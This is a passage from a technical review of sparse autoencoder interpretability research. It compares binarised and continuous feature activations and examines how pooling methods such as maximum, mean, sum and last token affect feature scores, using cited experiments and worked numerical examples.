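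These results come from a single training run, whereas those for the smaller model average three. Weighted scores also depend heavily on the few dense features that happen to be in the sample, so they are probably less stable than the plain ones. Binarisation did no clear harm to the labels, but whether it helped is unsettled.

### What the sizes were carrying

Quirke and colleagues worried that uninterpretable information can be "smuggled in" through the exact values of continuous activations. One of their continuous features fired inside Python documentation strings over the top 70% of its range, and on a mixture of non-code text below that. The size of the activation helps to distinguish code from the other text, but the feature's label describes symbols used in code and doesn't mention the other text.

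Forcing activations to be 0 or 1 was meant to stop activation sizes from carrying this information. They hypothesise that the information moved from the weak activations of many features into a few features that fire constantly and have no recognisable meaning, but they didn't test this directly. If they're right, the sizes in an ordinary SAE contain something that reconstruction needs, but much of it has little to do with the labelled concept. They couldn't recommend binary versions for most purposes, and suggested that future designs mix binary and continuous features, because some concepts are naturally continuous and others aren't.

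Binarisation also did not make features fire reliably. Quirke and colleagues found that a binary feature for the verb "search", which had perfect scores on both tests, did not fire on several occurrences of the word. The tests missed this because their non-activating examples were drawn at random, and random text rarely contains the word "search".

A further test measured how well small classifiers could recognise concepts using a few features. Binary features scored higher than continuous ones at three of the four SmolLM2-135M layers tested (66.9 against 60.3, 68.2 against 64.7, and 76.4 against 74.7) and lower at the first (64.5 against 69.4). The same pattern held after both kinds were fine-tuned to preserve the language model's predictions. The paper's text describes the results before fine-tuning as a loss for binary features, but that fits only the first layer. Recording only whether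 a feature fired therefore made reconstruction worse but often made concepts easier to recognise.

### A different binary autoencoder

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, also restrict features to 0 and 1, but for other reasons. They wanted to measure how much information a set of hidden states contains, and to get rid of features that fire almost always or almost never. The amount of information is very hard to calculate for long lists of real numbers, but easy for independent binary features because it depends only on how often each one fires. Their autoencoder therefore has no TopK step, and its training penalises both the total information in the features across a batch of tokens and features that fire together.

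In all five of Cho and colleagues' tests, on layers of two Llama models, the binary autoencoder's reconstruction error was 1.25 to 2 times that of a TopK SAE. Compared with a ReLU SAE, its error was about the same at one layer and more than a thousand times higher at another. Cho and colleagues see no significant loss of information from binarising, but these results suggest there may be some.

They then gave some of the precision back. Several binary outputs together can encode one number, in the way that binary digits do, and the decoder multiplies its vector by that number. Two bits allow four values, which amounts to off, weak, medium and strong. For one layer of Llama 3.2-1B, with the same number of decoder vectors throughout, they found:

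| Bits per feature | Possible values | Reconstruction error | Features in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0110 | 5,464 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0077 | 4,195 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.0070 | 3,023 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.0066 | 2,841 |

The second bit removed 30% of the error, and the next two bits together removed only another 10%. With two bits, the error was about the same as the TopK SAE's error at that layer (0.008), although TopK activations can take any positive value. Size evidently matters for reconstruction, but a very rough value gives most of the benefit.

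The last column fits the example of the two anger features. Cho and colleagues think that a binary autoencoder splits a continuous attribute into several features and that extra bits merge them again, which would explain why the number of features in use falls by almost half. Nobody has checked whether the split features correspond to degrees of a concept, such as irritation and fury. The features that merge could equally be neighbouring positions on a curve.

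The method for labelling features needed a measure of strength. Binary features have none, so the method instead used the base-2 logarithm of the gap between a feature's current value and its average. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens gets −0.01 when it fires, and one that fires on 40% gets −0.74. This measure ranks active features by rarity, but it gives a feature the same value every time it fires, so it can't replace intensity.

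Sizes can also be stored coarsely after an ordinary SAE has been trained. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, allow 7 bits for each active value when they calculate how compactly an SAE describes a hidden state. Specifying which feature is active takes 14 bits in an SAE with 16,384 features, so a 7-bit size would make up a third of the description.

### Discarding size from an ordinary SAE

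Researchers who use SAEs as tools rarely train their own, so they are more likely to binarise the activations of an existing one. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Less is Enough* to generate training data. They found SAE features relevant to a task, such as detecting toxic requests. Then they looked for features that were active somewhere in a reference dataset but nowhere in their synthetic one, and had a language model write texts to activate them. They measured coverage as the share of relevant features that at least one synthetic text activates.

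They compared this with two measures that use more of the data. One weights each feature by the share of texts that activate it, and the other by its average activation. The last column shows how well a toxicity detector trained on the resulting data ranked toxic requests above harmless ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect:

| Coverage measured by | Coverage (%) | Toxicity detection |
|---|---|---|
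| Presence | 81.78 | 62.60 |
| Frequency | 79.44 | 61.74 |
| Magnitude | 83.65 | 63.01 |

Without the synthetic data the detector scored 38.97, so recording only whether a feature fired gave 98% of the improvement that recording its magnitude did. The gap of 0.41 points between them is less than a tenth of the spread of 4.41 that Li and colleagues report for their main method. They attribute magnitude's slight lead to stronger activations being more reliable signs of a feature, which concerns whether the concept is present at all.

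The presence version still uses size, though. For each missing feature, the method shows the language model one text that activates it strongly and one that activates it weakly, and keeps only new texts whose activation exceeds a threshold. Raising that threshold from 1 to 2 improved the detector, but raising it to 4 made it worse because too few features were left. Li and colleagues therefore showed only that leaving size out of the coverage score loses little in a procedure that uses size elsewhere.

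Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, compared binarised and raw features more directly. They used published SAEs for three Gemma 2 models. To binarise a feature, they added up its activations over all the tokens of a text and recorded a 1 if the total exceeded 1. They then used logistic regression, a simple classifier, to sort the texts, for example into toxic and harmless ones. The binarised features did better than word counts and the model's hidden state at the last token, and the researchers made them their default.

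Raw values did better than binary ones, usually by a small margin, in some settings where the team had first kept only the 20 or 50 strongest features at each token, especially with 50. This may be because the selection already removes many weak activations, leaving fewer for the threshold to remove. When Gallifant and colleagues compared SAEs of different widths, scores fell as the dictionary grew, most steeply for raw features.

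The threshold applies to a feature's total activation across tokens, so it doesn't quite record whether the feature fired. Activations of 0.3 on four tokens add up to 1.2 and count as a 1, while a single activation of 0.9 counts as a 0. A long text can therefore pass the threshold with many weak activations. Binarising also puts every feature on the same scale, so a dense feature with a total of 400 no longer outweighs a rare one with a total of 5. Some of the advantage over raw totals may come from this shared scale, in which case rescaling the raw totals might have helped as much.

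All of these tasks involve sorting texts into categories. A classifier that only has to separate angry reviews from calm ones doesn't need to distinguish annoyed from furious, so binarising the activations could leave its accuracy unchanged even if they measured anger perfectly.

*On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (Asghari, Ram and Sinha, 2026) tested small networks trained on tables of data, rather than language models. Each network had a wide layer that keeps only its largest values, much like the encoder of a TopK SAE. Reducing those values to 0 or 1 lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on 73 tasks that asked for a category. On 48 tasks that asked for a quantity, it lowered R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain, by 0.010 to 0.038. The loss was more consistent on the quantity tasks, where it was statistically significant at every width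 of the layer. These results are only suggestive for SAEs, because the networks learned their features from the correct answers, unlike SAEs, and were trained with the values already limited to 0 or 1.

### Reconstructing, predicting and measuring

The size of an activation could be useful for reconstructing the hidden state, predicting a label, or measuring intensity. The experiments above give good evidence that it helps with reconstruction. The evidence for prediction is mixed, and discarding the size often made predictions no worse. None of the experiments tested whether size measures intensity.

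The size of an activation can help with reconstruction without measuring intensity. For example, Bhalla and colleagues found features that peak at particular years. No year is more intense than another, but replacing these activations with 1 would lose some information about where a year falls on each feature's activation curve and make the reconstruction worse.

Prediction is easier to mistake for measurement. Suppose an anger feature responds weakly to legal language by mistake, and strongly to anger of any degree:

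| Text | Anger rated by readers (0–10) | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Thank-you note | 0 | 0 |
| Contract | 0 | 1.5 |
| Annoyed review | 3 | 6.2 |
| Angry review | 6 | 5.8 |
| Furious review | 9 | 6.0 |

Recording only whether the feature fired would group the contract, a false alarm, with the angry texts. The size of the activation helps to predict which texts are angry, but among the three texts that contain any anger, it doesn't rise with the readers' ratings (the correlation is −0.5). Over all five texts, the correlation with the ratings is 0.81 for the activation and 0.51 for whether the feature fired. The activation does better only because its size distinguishes the contract from the angry texts.

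A threshold of 3 removes the same false alarm, and the resulting zeros and ones correlate with the ratings at 0.84, slightly higher than the raw activations do. Comparing raw values with a threshold of zero is therefore a poor test of intensity. A better test compares raw values with the best threshold, chosen on separate texts, and uses only texts in which the concept is present.

A model can also use the size of a number as a measure of degree. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code with nearly all of their weights set to zero, which makes individual calculations easier to trace. They found that some of the models' internal values can't be reduced to on or off. In one model, a single entry of the hidden state encodes how deeply lists are nested, and the model uses it to decide whether to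 close a list with one bracket or two. This entry isn't an SAE feature, but its size clearly carries information that affects the output.

The model computes this number by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. If each opening bracket counts as 1, a nested list with two of them in 10 tokens gives 0.2, and a flat list with one in 10 gives 0.1. A nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens gives 0.05, less than the short flat list. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did close them with one bracket instead of two. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment had the opposite effect, making the model close a flat list with two brackets. Among lists of similar length, the number would have looked like a good measure of depth.

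## What does each way of pooling tokens report?

The bracket-counting model failed on long lists because it divided its count by the number of tokens. A researcher who averages an anger feature's activations over a review does the same division, so the same outburst gets a lower score in a longer review. Taking the maximum or the sum avoids this problem but creates others, and the choice of pooling method can reverse the texts' ranking.

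### Six formulas and three texts

Suppose a text has T tokens, and one feature's activations on them are a₁, a₂, …, a_T. There are six common ways to combine them into one number:

| Pooling | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | max(a₁, …, a_T) | How active is the feature at its strongest token? |
| Mean | (a₁ + … + a_T) / T | How much activation is there per token? |
| Sum | a₁ + … + a_T | How much activation is there in total? |
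| Last token | a_T | How active is the feature at the end of the text? |
| Top-k mean | (sum of the k largest activations) / k | How active is the feature at its k strongest tokens? |
| Fraction of tokens | (number of tokens with activation above τ) / T | On how much of the text is the feature active? |

The threshold τ is often zero, and the k here has nothing to do with the K of a TopK SAE.

Text A is a 10-token complaint. The anger feature has an activation of 8 on the last token and 0 on the other nine. Text B is a mild complaint of 50 tokens, where the feature has an activation of 2 on 30 tokens, including the last, and 0 on the other 20. Text C is text A followed by 90 neutral tokens about opening hours.

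| Pooling | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 8 | 2 | 8 | A and C, then B |
| Mean | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.08 | B, A, C |
| Sum | 8 | 60 | 8 | B, then A and C |
| Last token | 8 | 2 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Top-5 mean | 1.6 | 2 | 1.6 | B, then A and C |
| Fraction above 0 | 10% | 60% | 1% | B, A, C |

B is the least angry text by the maximum and the angriest by the mean. Both orders are valid, but they suit different tasks. The maximum is better for searching a pile of letters for threats, because a single outburst matters wherever it occurs. For comparing the tone of two newspapers, the mean is probably better, since how much of each one is angry matters more.

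A mean over tokens, like an average over texts, depends on both how often the feature fires and how strongly. It equals the fraction of tokens that are active times their average activation, which is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 for A, 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for B and 0.01 × 8 = 0.08 for C. The feature fires four times as strongly on A's one active token as on any of B's, but B has the higher mean because the feature fires on a larger fraction of its tokens.

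The argument for using the last token is that most language models read from left to right, so the last hidden state draws on everything before it and can serve as a summary (*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, 2026). But the model also uses that hidden state to predict the next token, and at the end of text C it may no longer represent the anger at all. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, cite earlier evidence that the hidden state at a full stop summarises the sentence before it. If so, the last token of a long review may reflect its last sentence more than the whole review.

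### What each formula leaves out

*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) compares the sum, mean and maximum in a different kind of network, one that combines the values of neighbouring points in a graph. It proves that a sum can preserve the whole collection of values, including repeats, while a mean preserves only the proportion of each value and a maximum preserves only the set of distinct values. If every activation in a text occurred twice, the sum would double, but the mean and maximum would stay the same.

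The result for sums depends on first applying a suitable function to each value. A plain sum of activations loses information, since one token at 8 and four tokens at 2 both give 8. A researcher who records the number of tokens can multiply the mean by it to get the sum, but can't recover the sum from the maximum.

A mean can't distinguish one spike from steady weak firing. A feature with an activation of 0.8 on all ten tokens of a text would have a mean of 0.8, the same as for text A. Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, describe this problem for sentence vectors, which many systems produce by averaging over tokens. A feature can dominate the average through moderate activity throughout or an occasional large spike. The variance would distinguish the two texts, because it is 5.76 for text A and zero for the steady one.

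A feature's mean activation is exactly its coefficient in the average reconstruction. The decoder only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so decoding the mean activations gives the same vector as decoding every token and averaging the results. The maximum has no such interpretation. Different features usually reach their maxima on different tokens, so a list of maxima generally doesn't describe any hidden state, or any average of them.

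A maximum also depends on a single token. Suppose one more token in text B had an accidental activation of 12, perhaps because it was a typo, part of a quotation, or the first token of the text, where hidden states are often extreme. The maximum would jump from 2 to 12 and a top-5 mean would double from 2 to 4, while the mean would rise only from 1.2 to about 1.4.

Jiang and colleagues use the maximum to turn documents into lists of features. Nick and Lily, the project's joint first authors, said in an online discussion that they cared mostly about the largest extent to which a property appears in a text, and that they wanted a representation that did not depend on the text's length. They acknowledged that another method would be better for distinguishing a short text with one occurrence from a long text with many.

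The same choice arises in search. *CASPER* (2025), a search method for scientific papers, uses the maximum for ordinary vocabulary and a sum for research concepts, on the grounds that a relevant concept tends to be important throughout a paper. It first replaces each weight w with log(1 + w), so spikes count for less in the sum. Since log(1 + 8) is twice log(1 + 2), a token at 8 counts as much as two tokens at 2, rather than four such tokens.

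### How length affects the maximum

Adding text to the end of a document doesn't change the activations on earlier tokens, because the model reads from left to right. The maximum can therefore only rise or stay the same. (Adding text at the beginning can change all the later activations, so this guarantee no longer holds.)

Suppose a feature fires by accident with probability p at each token, independently of the other tokens. The chance that it stays at zero on all T tokens is (1 − p)^T, so the chance that it fires somewhere is

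1 − (1 − p)^T

For p = 0.001, this is 9.5% in a text of 100 tokens and 63% in a text of 1,000. Boureau, Ponce and LeCun (2010), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Feature Pooling in Visual Recognition*, used this formula for features of image patches. They also showed that two kinds of image are easiest to tell apart at an intermediate number of patches. The same arithmetic applies to texts. Suppose the anger feature fires on 1% of tokens in angry texts and on 0.1% of tokens in calm ones:

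| Length in tokens | Fires somewhere in a calm text | Fires somewhere in an angry text | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 8.6 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 53.9 |
| 255 | 22.5% | 92.3% | 69.8 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 100.0% | 36.8 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 100.0% | 0.7 |

Recording whether the feature fired anywhere in a text is most informative when the text is around 255 tokens long. At 10 tokens, the feature usually doesn't fire even when the text is angry, and at 5,000 it fires in almost every text, calm or angry.

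Real SAEs have firing rates in this range. The SAE that Jiang and colleagues used has 65,536 features, of which an average of 121, or 0.18%, are active at each token. If every feature fired independently at that rate, each would fire at least once in 84% of 1,000-token texts. The true share is lower because features differ in how often they fire and their activations cluster.

This matters when comparing sets of texts of different lengths. Jiang and colleagues compare language models by the share of responses in which a feature fires on at least one token, and follow up differences of more than 3 percentage points. Suppose a feature fires on 0.1% of tokens for two models, but one model writes 300 tokens per response and the other 600. The feature would fire in 26% of the first model's responses and 45% of the second's, a difference of 19 points. Jiang and colleagues then have a language model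 check the responses for each property they find, which should remove many of the accidental differences. Some effects of length would remain, because a longer response really is more likely to contain, say, a metaphor.

Boureau and colleagues called the independence assumption "clearly false" for images, where nearby patches resemble each other. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context too. Suppose accidental firing comes in runs of five tokens, with the same overall rate of 0.001. The runs then start at only a fifth of the rate, and the chance of firing somewhere is roughly

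1 − (1 − p/5)^T

This is 2% at 100 tokens and 18% at 1,000, much less than the 9.5% and 63% without clustering.

Firing can also be concentrated in certain texts. If a feature fires on 1% of tokens in one text out of ten and never in the others, its overall rate is still 0.001, but the share of texts in which it fires can't exceed 10%, however long the texts are. The simple formula therefore tends to overstate the share of texts in which a feature fires by accident. Der and colleagues report that features for concepts commonly activate at scattered positions instead of on neighbouring tokens, so the formula isn't always far off.

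The size of the maximum grows with length as well. Boureau and colleagues calculated this for activations that follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare. If the average is m, the expected maximum of n independent activations is

m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

With an average of 2, the expected maximum is 5.9 for 10 active tokens and 10.4 for 100. So a long angry review would tend to have a higher maximum than a short one, even if the anger at each active token was no stronger on average. Taking the maximum therefore doesn't give Nick and Lily the length-independent result they wanted.

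### How length affects the mean and the sum

In the worked example, the mean fell from 0.8 to 0.08 because the added tokens were neutral. Length alone doesn't lower the mean, since a feature that fires at the same rate and strength throughout has the same expected mean over 10 tokens as over 10,000. Programs that process many texts at once often add filler (empty tokens) to the shorter ones to make them all the same length, and this can also lower the mean. If text A were filled up to 100 tokens and the average included the filler, its mean would also be 0.08. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves filler out of both the sum and the token count.

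The mean is much less stable in short texts. Suppose a feature fires independently on 1% of tokens, always with an activation of 8. The expected mean is 0.08 at any text length. In texts of 1,000 tokens, the mean typically stays within about 0.025 of this. In texts of 10 tokens, it is zero about 90% of the time and at least 0.8 otherwise. A ranking by mean activation will therefore tend to have short texts at both the top and the bottom, even if only chance separates them from long ones.

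A sum grows in proportion to length when the feature fires at a steady rate, so a long and mildly irritated text can easily outscore a short and furious one. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, treat SAE features as if they were words in a search engine. They chose the sum because repeated weak activations can be useful evidence, which the maximum discards. They then take the square root of the sum and apply a standard search formula called BM25, which corrects for length. Apart from a factor for how rare the feature is, a text's score for one feature is

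w(k₁ + 1) / (w + k₁(1 − b + bT/T̄))

where w is the square root of the sum, T is the text's length and T̄ is the average length in the collection. The constant k₁ controls how quickly the score levels off as w grows, and b controls how strongly length counts against a text. With k₁ = 1.2, b = 0.75 and an average length of 50 tokens, the scores are 1.88 for A, 1.90 for B and 1.26 for C. B's lead over A was 60 to 8 in the plain sum and is now tiny. C drops below A because of its 90 neutral tokens, but by much less than it does with the mean.

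### Between the maximum and the mean

A top-k mean is the maximum when k is 1 and the mean when k equals the number of tokens. Text A scores higher than text B for k up to 3, the two tie at k = 4, and B scores higher from k = 5, so the choice of k affects which text is ranked as angrier.

Boureau and colleagues list several formulas that move smoothly from the mean to the maximum. One of them is

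((a₁^r + … + a_T^r) / T)^(1/r)

which equals the mean at r = 1 and approaches the maximum as r grows, because higher powers give large activations more weight:

| r | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mean) | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 2.53 | 1.55 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 3.71 | 1.69 | 1.72 |
| Infinite (maximum) | 8 | 2 | 8 |

Text A overtakes B at r = 2, and C also overtakes it at r = 3.

Of these formulas, only last-token pooling uses the order of the tokens. *Baseline Needs More Love* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proposes another method that does, for word vectors. It averages within each window of n consecutive words and then takes the maximum over all windows. With windows of five tokens, text A scores 8/5 = 1.6. Text B scores 2 if its 30 active tokens are all in a row, but only 1.2 if they are spread evenly, three in every five. Unlike a top-5 mean, this method can distinguish a sustained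 angry passage from irritation scattered through a text.

Shen and colleagues needed word order because their word vectors were the same in every context, so averaging them gives the same result for "not really good" and "really not good". Pooling SAE activations loses less information about word order, because each activation is computed from a hidden state that already depends on the preceding words.

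### Pooling followed by a threshold

If a researcher binarises the pooled number at zero, the choice between maximum, mean and sum makes no difference. Activations are never negative, so all three pooled numbers are positive if any token's activation is positive, and zero otherwise. Texts A, B and C each get a 1 under every method. The result still depends on length, because a longer text has more chances to contain a positive activation.

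The equivalence fails for numbers that can be negative, such as z-scores or the entries of a hidden state. For example, 3 and −5 have a positive maximum but a negative mean.

The three methods can also disagree at any threshold above zero. These are the texts that pass:

| Threshold | Maximum | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 1 | A, B, C | B | A, B, C |
| 3 | A, C | none | A, B, C |

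For non-negative activations, the mean is never larger than the maximum, and the maximum is never larger than the sum. A text that passes a threshold by its mean therefore also passes by its maximum, and one that passes by its maximum also passes by its sum. Binarising at 1 may be a very different test in a study that pools by mean than in one that pools by sum.

The result also depends on whether the threshold is applied before or after pooling. If each token's activation is first set to 1 when it passes the threshold and 0 otherwise, the maximum shows whether any token passed, the sum is the number of tokens that passed, and the mean is the fraction that passed.

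### Averaging before or after encoding

The formulas so far assume that the SAE encodes each token and the researcher then pools the activations. A researcher can instead average the hidden states and encode the average once. Wang and colleagues encode first for SAEs trained on single tokens and average first for SAEs trained on averages over longer stretches of text.

The two orders give different results because the encoder sets low values to zero. Suppose a feature's encoder computes f(x) = max(0, x − 1), and the inputs at four tokens are 3, 0, 0 and 0.

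- Averaging first gives an input of 0.75, which is below 1, so the activation is 0.
- Encoding first gives activations of 2, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5.

Without the zeroing step, the order wouldn't matter, because the rest of the encoder only multiplies and adds. The order also makes no difference when the feature is active at every token. For example, inputs of 4 and 2 give an activation of 2 in either order.

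Averaging the inputs before encoding therefore tends to remove isolated spikes and keep steady signals. With the same encoder, text A's activation of 8 comes from an input of 9. If the inputs at inactive tokens are all 0, the average input is 0.9 for A, 1.8 for B and 0.09 for C. Encoding these averages gives 0, 0.8 and 0, so only B still registers as angry.

Averaging first can give a higher activation than encoding first if the encoder uses JumpReLU, but never if it uses ReLU. Suppose the JumpReLU threshold is 1 and a feature's values at four tokens, before thresholding, are 2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. Encoding first keeps only the 2, for a mean of 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.1, which passes the threshold and keeps its full size. Weak evidence from tokens where the feature would not have fired can therefore raise the pooled activation.

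An SAE trained on single tokens also reconstructs averaged hidden states poorly. When Der and colleagues gave one the average over a whole message in a conversation, its normalised squared error was 0.355, compared with 0.162 on single tokens. They concluded that the averages are very different from the hidden states it was trained on. One likely difference is length, since averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter one. For example, (3, 0) and (0, 3) each have length 3, but their average, (1.5, 1.5), has length of about 2.1. Der and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, train new SAEs on averaged hidden states. Those SAEs learn their own features, so their activations are not on the same scale as pooled activations from an ordinary SAE.

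## Which pooling methods work best in experiments?

The best method depends on the task. The maximum was better for telling one text from another, the sum was slightly better for search, and the last token was better for comparing single sentences across languages. SAEs trained on averaged hidden states captured the general character of a text better than ordinary SAEs did, but fewer of its details. All of these experiments measured how useful pooled features are for some task. None compared pooled activations with ratings of how strongly a text expresses a concept such as anger, so we can't tell from them which method would measure that best.

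### Sum or maximum

Clavié and colleagues compared summing activations across tokens with taking the maximum in their search engine. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features, 16 of them active per token, on three retrieval models (language models trained to match queries with documents). Replacing the sum with the maximum made the search results slightly but consistently worse. They attribute this to the loss of repeated weak activations.

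The kind of features found would also favour the sum. Gemini 3 Pro classified most of them as being about broad topics, such as archaeology or software development, about a third as responding to particular words, and a tenth as responding to narrow concepts. A topic usually comes up throughout a relevant document, so it matters how often its feature fires. The search formula may also have helped the sum, because its correction for length suits totals that grow with the text. A maximum grows much more slowly, so the same correction could penalise long documents too heavily.

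The maximum did better than the sum when Der and colleagues tested whether features can identify a text. They trained an ordinary SAE with 32,768 features on the chat model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and pooled its activations over each of 2,000 chatbot responses. For each response, they kept the 128 features with the highest pooled values. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the labels of those features and asked it to pick the matching response out of ten. It picked correctly 95.0% of the time with the maximum and 87.0% with the sum.

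Here, pooling determines which features are listed. Suppose that in a response about pasta, a feature for the word "carbonara" has an activation of 30 on one token, and a feature for cooking advice has an activation of 2 on each of 100 tokens. The maximum ranks "carbonara" first, by 30 to 2, and the sum ranks cooking advice first, by 200 to 30. "Carbonara" is more useful for picking the response out of ten, while cooking advice is a better summary of it. Both rankings compare raw activations of different features, so both favor features that tend to have large activations.

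Results were mixed on whether the sum works best for describing a response. Sonnet summarized each response in 24 fields, such as topic, tone and certainty. In one test, Sonnet chose which of two lists of features covered the summary more completely. In another, it ranked five lists, including three from SAEs trained partly or wholly on averages. The last test used no judge and measured how similar the labels were to the summary by comparing numerical representations of their meaning.

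| Pooling | Identified the response | Won pairwise comparisons | Average rank (1 is best) | Similarity to summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% | 2.47 | 0.617 |
| Sum | 87.0% | 60.2% | 2.36 | 0.647 |

The maximum did better in the pairwise comparisons, but the sum did better in the other two tests of description. When Der and colleagues read the lists themselves, they thought the sum captured the general character of a response far more reliably than the maximum.

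In one of their text classification settings, Gallifant and colleagues keep only the 20 or 50 strongest features at each token, then sum over tokens. They call this "token level max pooling", although it doesn't take a maximum over tokens. About 100 features are active per token, so this discards roughly four-fifths or half of them. Classification improved when they kept 50 instead of 20, which suggests that the weaker features contained useful information. That fits the search result, but the experiment summed over tokens in every case, so it doesn't show that the sum is better than the maximum or the mean. If toxic texts in a dataset tend to be longer than harmless ones, a classifier that uses sums can also exploit the difference in length.

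### The last token

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* measures how many features stay active when a sentence changes its language, script or wording. It uses 300 sentences and every layer of Gemma-3-27B. The overlap between two texts is the number of features active in both, divided by the number active in at least one. These are the averages with last-token pooling:

| Comparison | Overlap |
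|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence in Latin and Cyrillic letters | 0.73 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Same sentence in Serbian and Russian | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| Unrelated English and Russian sentences | 0.13 |

Mean pooling gave the same order, but the results varied erratically from layer to layer. Max pooling gave an overlap close to 1. Only last-token pooling clearly separated the related sentences from the unrelated ones.

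The overlap depends only on which features are active. With a threshold of zero, the maximum and the mean would have given identical results if the experiment had encoded each token before pooling. They differ, so at least one of the two methods probably pooled the hidden states and then encoded the result. That could also explain the overlap near 1. Taking the maximum of each hidden-state entry separately produces a vector that no token had. If the extreme entries come from the same place in every sentence, such as the first token, the pooled vectors will be similar and activate nearly the same features. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against taking the maximum of SAE activations.

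The texts also favored last-token pooling because they were single sentences of about 20 words. The method may work less well on longer texts, such as a 300-word review that ends with a side topic like parking.

Last-token pooling also affects the paper's main finding, that features with labels about content often miss the same content in Serbian. At the deepest layer tested for this, features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase missed 7.3% of English paraphrases, 25.6% of Serbian sentences in Latin letters and 34.6% of those in Cyrillic. A "miss" here means the feature was zero at the last token, so a feature for borders could fire on the Serbian word for "border" in the middle of the sentence and still count as a miss. Counting a feature as active if it fired anywhere in the sentence could only lower the miss rate for the same features and sentences or leave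 it unchanged.

### SAEs trained on averages

A researcher can also pool first and train the SAE on the result. Der and colleagues averaged the hidden states over each turn of a conversation (one message from the user or the assistant) and trained an SAE to reconstruct these averages. They used an ordinary SAE architecture and loss.

According to Anthropic, the practical reason to use a turn-averaged SAE is that it produces far fewer activations per response. An average response in the chatbot data has about 168 tokens. With 128 active features per token, an ordinary SAE produces about 21,500 positive activations for one response, many of them for syntax or particular words. The turn-averaged SAE produces about 128, however long the response is. Der and colleagues expect averaging to favour general features because details of wording change from token to token and largely cancel out, while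 topic and style persist.

One example was picked by hand to illustrate the contrast between an ordinary SAE and a turn-averaged one. In it, the assistant wrongly states that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The ordinary SAE's most active features were about digits and numerical reasoning, while the turn-averaged SAE had a feature labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles".

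In the test with ten responses, the turn-averaged features identified the right response 73.9% of the time, well below the 95.0% for the ordinary SAE with max pooling. In the pairwise description tests, the judge preferred the turn-averaged features to those selected by max pooling 79.7% of the time (77% in Anthropic's shorter summary). The turn-averaged features also did best in the other two description tests, with an average rank of 2.03 and a similarity of 0.663.

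The size of this preference depends on the judge model and how it is prompted. When Der and colleagues wrote the start of Sonnet's answer, a common way to get answers in a fixed format, its preference for the turn-averaged features over the maximum dropped to 50.6%, no better than chance. Three other set-ups, two of them with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, gave between 67.8% and 84.4%. The similarity measure doesn't have this problem, but it still relies on the labels. The labelling model read whole responses for the turn-averaged SAE, but saw individual tokens highlighted for the ordinary SAE. Labels written from highlighted tokens will tend to be about tokens, so part of the difference may come from the labels instead of the features.

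The turn-averaged SAE reconstructed single tokens poorly. Its squared error was 1.8 times the squared length of the hidden states, which is worse than outputting zeros. Der and colleagues therefore also trained a nested SAE, in which the first half of the features must reconstruct the average over the turn and all of them together must reconstruct each token. It did both almost as well as the two specialised SAEs, but its features were worse at identifying responses. The sum beat the maximum by 70.6% to 57.3% on that task, whereas the maximum had done better with the ordinary SAE. Nearly all of the top 128 features came from the half trained on averages. A feature's activation on its strongest token probably means little if the feature describes a whole response, though it means a great deal if the feature detects a rare word. So whether the sum or the maximum works better can depend on the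 SAE, even on the same task.

Averaging features over turns leaves researchers with far fewer features when they trace how one affects another, but it makes the estimated effects less accurate. A conversation of ten turns and 250 tokens needs about 5,000 turn-level features across four layers, compared with about 128,000 token-level ones. Der and colleagues checked the estimates by pushing the hidden states along a feature's decoder vector and measuring how later features changed. Over 300 conversations, the estimates matched the measured effects less closely for turn-averaged features than for token-level ones.

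Feeding an average to an SAE trained only on single tokens is riskier, because such SAEs reconstruct averages poorly. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, averaged Gemma 2 9B's hidden states over each of several hundred short passages and compared how well different methods, including an SAE, identified the five main concepts. Their own method, in which a language model looks up similar hidden states in a database, covered the main concepts better than the SAE did. They take this to suggest that SAEs don't yet reveal much beyond what one can look up in the training data. But they gave the SAE only averages, which it wasn't trained on, and it might have done better if they had encoded each token and then pooled.

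### What should an averaged SAE predict?

Wang and colleagues separated the effect of averaging from the effect of what the SAE learns to predict. They split documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens, ran pairs of neighbouring chunks through Qwen3.5-9B-Base separately, and averaged the hidden states of each. Write μ_A and μ_B for the averages of two neighbouring chunks. The three SAEs learn these tasks:

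- Mean-Chunk reconstructs μ_A from μ_A.
- Cross-Chunk predicts μ_B from μ_A, and μ_A from μ_B.
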